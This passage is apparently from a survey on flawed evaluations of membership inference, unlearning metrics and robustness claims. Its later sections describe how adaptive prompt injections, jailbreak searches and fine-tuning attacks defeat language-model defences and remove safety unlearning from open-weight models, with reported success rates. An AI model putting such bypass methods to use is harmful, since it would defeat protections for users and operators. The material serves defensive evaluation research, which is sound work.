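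LAION-MI, a set of captioned pictures, was the only dataset that Emelyanov and colleagues found mostly unaffected. Their classifier found 1.11% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, about what guessing would achieve. But Das and colleagues, who had included LAION-MI among the eight datasets they tested, found 8.9% of its members from the captions. The dataset's designers had machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, so some unusual characters appeared only in the members' captions. The pictures may be well matched even though the captions are not. A blind baseline can therefore fail even when members and non-members differ, just as an attack can fail on a model that leaks membership.

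### Membership scores as evidence of training

A successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage only if its success comes from the model. If a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, can reach the same score, the model might leak nothing. This is a false alarm for a privacy auditor, but it is more serious for a developer accused of training on a particular book.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used DE-COP, a membership inference attack, to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 copyrighted O'Reilly Media books. DE-COP tests whether a model can pick out a human-written passage from machine-written variations of it. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on the paywalled parts of the books, which they interpret as strong recognition.

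The claim became firmer as others repeated it. SSRC (2025), the research council that hosts the project, announced the study under a headline stating that OpenAI's models had trained on non-public copyrighted content. eWeek's *AI Controversy* described the AUC as the likelihood that the models trained on one or more of the books. The AUC measures how well the test ranks one group above another. An AUC of 0.82 doesn't mean an 82% chance that OpenAI used the books, and it gives no information about any single book.

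The study does have a useful control in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cut-off date, whose results showed no knowledge of the books. A blind classifier would give the same result whichever model was under test, so differences in the books' dates or style alone can't explain why the two models scored differently. The control makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the books, because the larger model may also be better at recognizing human writing or may have learned more about the books' subjects from other sources.

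According to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, better benchmarks would not solve the problem for commercial models. An accuser has to show that the attack would rarely point to text $x$ if the developer had not used it. Let $T(f,x)$ be the attack's score for model $f$, let $S$ be the range of scores that the accuser treats as proof, and let $D_0$ be the training data without $x$. The false-positive rate is then

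$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big].$$

The false-positive rate is a probability over many possible models, all trained without $x$. Estimating it would mean retraining the model repeatedly on data that only the developer has. Accusers usually keep the one existing model and try the attack on other texts instead, which measures something else. Suppose models trained without a certain article would still predict it well in half of all training runs, but would always predict other unseen articles badly. The accuser would estimate a false-positive rate of 0%, when the true rate is 50%.

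Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

Zhang and colleagues suggest methods that avoid these problems. A publisher can choose a meaningless string at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and hide it in a web page before anyone collects the page. Later, the publisher ranks all the strings in the set by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the page, the hidden string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it comes in the top $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 possible strings, treating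 a place in the top ten as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Watermarks in the text can also work, as can getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Hidden strings and watermarks don't help with books already on sale without them.

Membership scores may still be useful for deciding what to investigate. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a copyright owner who wants a list of possibly infringed works to check by other means. For that purpose, a missed work is worse than a false alarm.

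A court needs stronger evidence and may have better sources for it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. They also found that membership inference attacks did much worse when a developer fine-tuned a model on paraphrases of the texts in question, and concluded that such attacks are not enough on their own for copyright auditing.

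### What attacks score on properly matched data

As a remedy, Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split a known dataset at random, such as models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set. Running a blind baseline as well shows whether the split worked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why this matters even for the Pile. For some models, the developers removed duplicates from the Pile's training data but not from its test set. Removing test texts that also appear in the training data doesn't fully fix this, because two copies of a rare document can both survive in the test set but not in the training set. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on one such split.

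Wang and colleagues used the order of training to separate members from non-members. The developers of the Pythia language models had shuffled the texts before training and saved copies of each model along the way. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved at step 97,000, shortly before the model had seen all the data once, and counted texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Because the texts were shuffled, this split is random. Four blind classifiers, which do not use the model, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored in the same range, and none was significantly better than chance.

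This could mean that the models leak very little or that the attacks are poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to find out which by running LiRA, the per-example attack that U-LiRA adapts to unlearning. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. For models that saw each text once, with an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. A strong attack can therefore detect members where weak ones may fail, though not very reliably. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently marked as members were in fact members.

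Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. When a model with 140 million parameters was trained on its data ten times, the AUC reached 0.80. All of these models are very small by current standards.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested less compute-intensive attacks on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The developers of these OLMo 2 models have published all the training data. Shi and colleagues searched it to exclude non-members that overlapped heavily with it, then chose members that resembled the remaining non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, dates. Some differences may remain because the two groups were carefully matched rather than split at random. The blind classifier had an AUC within 0.02 of chance on each of the nine types of data.

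Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average AUC, at 0.68. One was Zlib, a simple method from 2021 that compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. But membership inference can evidently work very well on some of a model's training data and fail completely on other parts. Zlib reached 0.99 against the largest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the more effective attacks averaged 0.50 on academic papers, which is no better than chance.

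Shi and colleagues then undid the matching by keeping the non-members and choosing members at random from the training data. This changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42, raising some scores and lowering others. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the score of an attack based on the model's loss by 0.29 but lowered the Zlib attack's by 0.31. Distribution shift can therefore make a working attack seem to fail, as well as inflate the score of a poor one, so researchers can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount.

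## Forget quality and privacy leakage in language-model unlearning

Researchers who make language models unlearn texts often report two scores, "forget quality" and "PrivLeak" (privacy leakage). Both formulas include the retrained baseline, which MIA-Efficacy leaves out. But forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and PrivLeak is the result of a single membership inference attack, so neither score measures as much as its name suggests.

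### How TOFU measures forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced forget quality in *TOFU*, a benchmark built on 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can therefore produce the retrained baseline with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

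One of the questions asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. A model may have learned the exact sentence from its training data, so the test uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde{a}$, and compares it with a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five false answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio for question $q$ is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

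Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that answers don't score lower just for being long. If a model assigns the false answers an average probability of 0.2 per token and the true answer 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might assign about 0.4 to both, for a ratio of 1.

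Even a retrained model won't have a ratio of 1 on every question, because some true answers are easier to guess than others. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between them:

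$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|.$$

Forget quality is the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

### What a high p-value means

A high p-value only means that the test didn't detect a difference between the two models. There may be no difference, or too few questions to reveal it. Maini and colleagues, however, interpret a high p-value as strong forgetting.

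When both models answer the same $N$ questions, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-ND^2}$, so for a fixed gap it falls very quickly as questions are added. The approximation is slightly too high for small sets, so the table gives exact values for 40 questions:

| Questions in the forget set | Forget quality if the gap is 0.15 | Smallest gap that gives a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
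| 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

The same gap can look like excellent forgetting with 40 questions and complete failure with 400, even though the test works correctly in both cases. Maini and colleagues compared two models that had both been fine-tuned without the same 40 questions, and got a p-value of 0.7659, which corresponds to a gap of 0.15. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance with 40 questions, but very rarely does with 400.

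Sample size can also create false trends. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested SPUL, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned prompt to steer it away from the forgotten facts. Forget quality was 0.266 with 40 questions, 0.006 with 200 and about 0.001 with 400, and the paper concluded that the method breaks down as the forget set grows. But the gaps calculated from those p-values are about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, so the measured gap shrank while the score fell by a factor of more than 200. Because small samples exaggerate gaps, this doesn't prove that SPUL worked better on larger sets, but the falling score is no evidence that it worked worse.

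Forget quality is still in use. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, reports the p-value for TOFU and for a separate task with only 20 questions to forget. With so few questions, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the gap is at least 0.45.

Some problems would remain even with more questions. The test compares two collections of ratios and ignores which question each ratio belongs to. Suppose the retrained model answers only the guessable half of the questions correctly, while the unlearned model answers only the other half correctly. The two collections could be identical, giving a perfect forget quality of 1, even though the unlearned model has kept the facts that cannot be guessed. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that the result also depends heavily on whether the reference is the original answer or a paraphrase.

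Maini and colleagues themselves warn that a model producing gibberish can have high forget quality, because it gives true and false answers similarly low probabilities. They therefore also report "model utility", which combines nine measurements of how well the model still answers other questions and is low for a broken model.

The test does catch crude failures, and as with an attack, finding a failure is stronger evidence than not finding one. With 400 questions, a model that had trained on all the data and unlearned nothing got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Even with 40 questions, none of the four simple unlearning methods in the original paper reached 0.05.

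### The attack behind "privacy leakage"

PrivLeak comes from *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether models can unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. One of its six criteria is "no privacy leakage", which *MUSE* defines as making it "impossible to detect" that the model ever trained on the forget set. Meeting that definition would require resistance to every possible attack.

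The score uses one attack, Min-K% Prob. It looks at the tokens in a text that the model found least likely, on the theory that a text the model has trained on will contain few big surprises. Like the attack behind MIA-Efficacy, it is a population attack. Shi and colleagues calculate its AUC, which here is the probability that a random forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. They then compare the result with the retrained baseline:

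$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. Before unlearning, the original model's AUC was close to 0 and its PrivLeak was −99.8%, because it predicted the articles it had trained on far better than the others. A large negative score therefore means that the model still retains the texts, while a large positive score means over-unlearning. The target is zero, and Shi and colleagues accept anything within five percentage points of it.

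This is a better design than MIA-Efficacy, because a method can't improve its score by over-unlearning. The result for the original model is also a positive control, since it shows that the attack can detect membership when the model has plainly memorised the texts. But a score near zero shows only that this attack does about as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one, averaged over all the texts.

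Because AUC is an average, PrivLeak can be zero even when an attacker can identify every forgotten text. Suppose unlearning makes half of the forgotten texts far less familiar than any unseen text and leaves the other half far more familiar than any unseen text. A random forgotten text then looks less familiar than a random unseen one exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is zero, but an attacker can still find all the forgotten texts by flagging both extremes.

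A model can also score well on PrivLeak because it has stopped working. Shi and colleagues tried eight methods on the news articles. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, came closest to zero, with a PrivLeak of 5.2%, but the resulting model scored 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to remember. PrivLeak, like forget quality, needs to be read alongside a measure of usefulness.

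Some later papers describe PrivLeak more modestly. *EvoMU* (2026) calls it a "privacy-leakage proxy" and warns that Min-K% Prob results can vary widely depending on which texts researchers sample. *GROM* (2026) also uses the word "proxy" when it defines the score, but drops it when reporting results. There, citing a PrivLeak of −3.80, it describes the change in "privacy leakage" as its most important improvement on the news articles.

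Membership is also only one kind of privacy. Someone whose phone number is in the training data may care less about whether an attacker can prove it was there than about whether the model will reveal it. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearned models still reveal personal details from the emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company, so it leaves out Min-K% Prob, which tests for membership. It still reports trying the attack, which had an AUC of 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards. It calls this worse than chance, which may be too harsh, since in MUSE a low AUC is a sign of membership. The more serious problem is that the attack barely worked on the original model, so it could hardly have shown whether unlearning made a difference.

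### Questioning models that had passed

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether models with good scores still revealed the forgotten facts under adversarial questioning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on TOFU and applied four unlearning methods that change the weights. NPO trains the model to avoid its old answers, and SimNPO is a simpler version. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten material.

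A second language model then prompted the unlearned model with each of the 40 questions in eight styles of adversarial wording, revising prompts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | PrivLeak | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
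| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 leaked on about three quarters of the attempts, only slightly less often than the unprotected model. SimNPO also had a PrivLeak within MUSE's range for success. RMU leaked the most and had the lowest forget quality, but this is weak evidence that the score predicts leaks, because with 40 questions, scores of 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to gaps of 0.125 and 0.15, which differ by a single question.

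Some of the leaks are unmistakable. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is supposed to have won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The AltPO model repeated the reference answer about the prize word for word, which it could hardly have done by guessing. The main example in the paper is less convincing. The SimNPO model correctly said that the same author was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never read about Al-Kuwaiti might guess that from the surname.

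That is why the lack of a retrained baseline matters. Gupta and colleagues did not put a retrained model through the same questioning, so nobody knows how many "leaks" it would have produced by guessing. The judge also made mistakes. One author checked ten hand-picked responses without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with seven of them. In one of the other three, a model made up the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents, and the judge scored the false answer 0.739, well above the threshold. Another response revealed the correct fact but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but if the judge often counts fluent inventions as leaks, all the rates in the table are too high, including the one for the unprotected model.

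Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and found a correlation of 0.924. This shows that the judge was consistent, but doesn't confirm that its scores reflected factual accuracy, because a false answer about somebody's parents can share most of its words with the true one.

The study is therefore good evidence that models with high forget quality can still hold and reveal forgotten facts. It is much weaker evidence about how often they do so, because it covers one small model and two forgotten authors.

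### What closeness to retraining promises

Defenders of forget quality can reply that it was meant to measure closeness to the retrained baseline, not resistance to an adversary. Maini and colleagues defined it that way and presented it as a test that researchers could realistically run. They considered the approach of a 2023 unlearning competition, which compared many unlearned and retrained models and ran membership inference attacks on them, but judged it infeasible for large language models because it required more than 500 copies of the model. They also acknowledged that forget quality doesn't fully capture the formal definition of approximate unlearning.

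This is a fair defence of the formula, but Maini and colleagues also wrote that a high p-value indicates "strong forgetting" and a low one "a privacy leakage". Readers who use the score to judge whether a model has forgotten are following the paper's own interpretation.

Closeness to retraining is also a stricter standard than the reply suggests. As in the unlearning game, an attacker facing a model that behaved like a retrained one could do no better than guess. If an unlearned model recites the sentence about the Prix Goncourt and a retrained one never would, the two aren't close, whatever the p-value. Forget quality measures closeness with one statistic on one fixed list of questions, while the adversarial test checks for differences elsewhere.

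### Testing the metrics themselves

The best way to test whether a metric detects knowledge is to try it on models known to have or lack that knowledge. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who include three of TOFU's five authors, did this in *OpenUnlearning*, shared software for testing unlearning. They trained 30 models on data containing the facts in TOFU's largest forget set and 30 on similar data without them. They define a metric's faithfulness as the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

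They also measured robustness, using a large collection of unlearned models. They left out any that had become much less useful or that the metric did not consider unlearned. One test rounds the model's weights to four bits each, which makes the model smaller. Rounding can't teach a model anything, so if it brings signs of the forgotten facts back, the metric had missed them. The other test briefly retrains the unlearned model on the forgotten questions and compares its progress with that of a retrained baseline seeing them for the first time. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the metric before and after rounding, with higher values meaning more knowledge, and let $\Delta$ be the increase after retraining on the forgotten questions. The scores are

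$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right).$$

If the unlearned model gains 0.4 and the retrained one 0.2, $R$ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unlearned model's larger gain suggests that it is recovering old information rather than learning it anew. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which is low if either is low.

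Extraction strength came first among the 12 metrics, with 0.85 overall. It measures how little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest correctly. Exact memorisation, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, came second with 0.80. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric, at 0.95, but its robustness was only 0.59. Min-K% Prob was nearly as faithful, at 0.93, but even less robust, at 0.52. Dorna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rounding the weights reversed a favourable PrivLeak result.

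The 12 metrics did not include forget quality or PrivLeak, although the study tested the measurements they are built from, including a modified truth ratio. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so a high value means that the model knows the fact, whereas in TOFU's original formula it means the opposite.

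In May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, pointed out a flaw in the robustness scores. The formulas penalise a metric when signs of knowledge increase, but not when they fall for a bad reason, such as rounding having damaged the model's ability to write. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}.$$

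They applied it to 20 metrics, including the original 12, and 150 unlearned models:

| Metric | Overall score, Dorna and colleagues | Overall score, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength still did well, but the truth ratio and Min-K% Prob swapped positions in the ranking. The two studies used different unlearned models, so the new formulas may not explain the whole change. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Min-K% Prob that, like PrivLeak, measures the distance from a retrained baseline. It scored 0.79, hardly better than the raw attack, and was less stable when they rounded the weights.

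A new metric from Lee and colleagues scored highest, at 0.95. They copy the unlearned model's internal activations, layer by layer, into the original model, which still contains the facts. If the original model can still produce the answer from these activations, the unlearned model had kept the information. One model had been trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the facts it was supposed to forget. By this measure, the training had removed much of the information needed to answer yes-or-no questions, but almost none about names, book titles or biographical details. Lee and colleagues designed both the metric and the revised scoring rule, and tested them only on TOFU, so other researchers need to confirm the ranking.

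Forget quality did better in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that handle both pictures and text. The study evaluated 13 metrics, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test itself, which had the highest faithfulness (0.991) and a robustness of 0.80. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, ranked first overall. The faithfulness result is the most direct evidence that TOFU's comparison can separate models that know the facts from models that don't, though it comes from a single model and benchmark.

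The same paper also uses "Forget Quality" for a composite of eight measurements, one of which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. On this composite, the retrained baseline scored 0.696, a model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.687, and the best unlearning method scored 0.781. A reader who knew the term from TOFU would take the highest score to mean the closest match to retraining, but the model that had unlearned nothing scored much closer to the retrained baseline.

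## Robustness claims tested on attacks fixed in advance

Gupta and colleagues got forgotten facts out of unlearned models partly because the questioning model revised the prompts that failed. Many tests of safety defences omit that step. Researchers run a set of known attacks against the new defence and report how few succeed. These attacks are static, meaning that someone fixed them before knowing which defence they would face. An attack is adaptive if its designers built or tuned it against the specific defence being tested, as a determined attacker would. Readers who see the word "robust" will usually assume that the defence has survived adaptive attacks.

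### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2026

Researchers have debated this problem longest for image classifiers. In the usual threat model, the attacker may change each pixel slightly, for instance by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. In practice, researchers estimate it by counting the images on which a particular attack fails.

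Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. A single-step attack calculates the gradient once and makes one change. An iterative attack makes many small changes and recalculates the gradient after each. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe iterative attacks as strictly stronger when the attacker has full access to the model. Reporting accuracy under a single-step attack as "adversarial robustness" therefore implies a stronger test than the one that was run. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wrote that most papers still relied on one iterative attack or on weaker versions of it, such as the single-step one.

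Iterative attacks can fail too, if the defence makes the gradient useless. A defence might round the pixel values, for example, so that a small change has no effect until it crosses a rounding boundary. The attack then has no useful gradient to follow, although pictures that fool the model still exist within the permitted limit. Athalye and colleagues, who call this effect obfuscated gradients, re-tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine had claimed robustness against adaptive attackers with full access. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that worked around the effect defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% on four of the seven.

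The other two defences trained the classifier on attacked pictures. One generated the pictures with an iterative attack and kept 47% accuracy. The other generated new ones with single-step attacks only and kept 15%, even though Athalye and colleagues allowed changes only half as large in its test.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient. One sign serves as a positive control. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with another, so an attack that still fails on some pictures must be faulty. Other signs are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or that an attacker who can only send queries beats one with full access. They warned that these signs may not reveal every case. Even so, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers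 had begun to use the list as a sufficient test of whether a defence was sound.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They chose 13 recent defences that illustrated different ideas and got past all of them. Most of the defended classifiers were no more robust than a baseline model. Twelve of the 13 defence teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

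Some papers called their evaluations "adaptive" when they had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. In other evaluations, the attack maximised a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools, but no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

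In the same year, Croce and Hein automated as much of the work as they could with AutoAttack. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, because badly tuned attacks often fail for trivial reasons. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by the same constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A standard iterative attack then fails, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%.

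AutoAttack is partly adaptive. Croce and Hein fixed the procedure in advance, but it uses the model under test to search for new changes to each picture. It can't detect an unusual defence and change its method to suit it, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. Croce and Hein therefore call it a "minimal test" and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

The field has largely accepted AutoAttack as a minimum test. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 under almost the same limit on changes to each picture. Later attacks pushed the 2018 model's figure below 47%, so the real improvement is somewhat larger than 28 percentage points. Sharing a minimum test has evidently not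 prevented progress, and has made it measurable. But the best model still mislabels a quarter of the pictures under attack, and it labels only 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel found that robustness papers rarely report this last comparison.

### Defences for language models

Language models brought new threats. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers tested defences against these threats less rigorously than others had tested image classifiers a decade earlier. Many papers reused a fixed set of published prompts that had worked on older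 models. Others ran a general-purpose search with little compute and did not adapt it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, using both automated searches and people to find attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two results for MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, can be compared directly because both come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does tasks such as banking and booking travel. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

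An adaptive attacker may know how the defence works and can also keep revising failed attempts. Results for another defence, MELON, help to separate these two advantages. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full information. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped relatively few of the attacks.

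These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed the original papers' different test procedures and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also found that automated search succeeded in 69% of one subset of scenarios, while the more than 500 entrants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Even the high rates are therefore lower bounds, though a stronger attack could add little to a rate of 96%.

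Later comparisons also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers set up the test. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. They tested the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of easier targets.

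He and colleagues also propose a defence, and report that six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. That is stronger evidence than a static test would give, but it covers only six attacks, which they chose themselves.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) makes a more even comparison, because both rates come from the same 1,024 web-browsing tasks. Across seven models, the original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Four of the models show how the ranking changed:

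| Model | Original injections | Revised injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

The original injections make Kimi K2 look safer than Sonnet 5, but the revised ones succeed against Kimi K2 three times as often as against Sonnet 5. The original ranking also rests on very few successes, six of 1,024 tasks (0.59%) for Kimi K2 and 21 (2.05%) for Sonnet 5. Some of the increase in success rates after revision comes from having more attempts. If each attempt on GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks. The actual rate was 65.23%, which suggests that revising the injections also helped a good deal.

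An adaptive test can give a lower attack success rate than a static one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hand-written adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that works outside the language model. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. An adaptive attacker can also use the standard attack, so 4.2% is the better estimate of the minimum risk, and the lower figure mainly shows that the new attack was poor. The paper acknowledges that this figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Reporting only the adaptive rate would have made Progent look safer than the static test did.

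Progent may still be a good defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks and found that some provided protection, especially those that act on the whole system around the model and don't depend on its wording or training.

### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

An attacker who can download a model's weights can also retrain it. Relearning tests imitate this. Dorna and colleagues, for example, briefly retrained unlearned models on the forgotten questions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, an unprotected Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5%, and the unlearning method RMU reduced the score to 31.2%. After fine-tuning, the RMU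 model averaged 64.9%, so most of the apparent forgetting had disappeared.

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method to prevent this. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model remains safe "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". They assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited compute, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, and exclude jailbreak prompts. For biology, this range was a list of up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The TAR model's average score after them was 35.2%, far below any earlier method's.

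The list of 26 attacks is less varied than its length suggests. Twenty of them fine-tune the model on the same collection of texts with different settings, and TAR's training also used that collection. Only two use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less compute. Suppose a safeguard held the score to 25% against the other 24 attacks but let it return to 70.5% under those two. The average would be 28.5%, better than TAR's, yet anyone could remove the safeguard with parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

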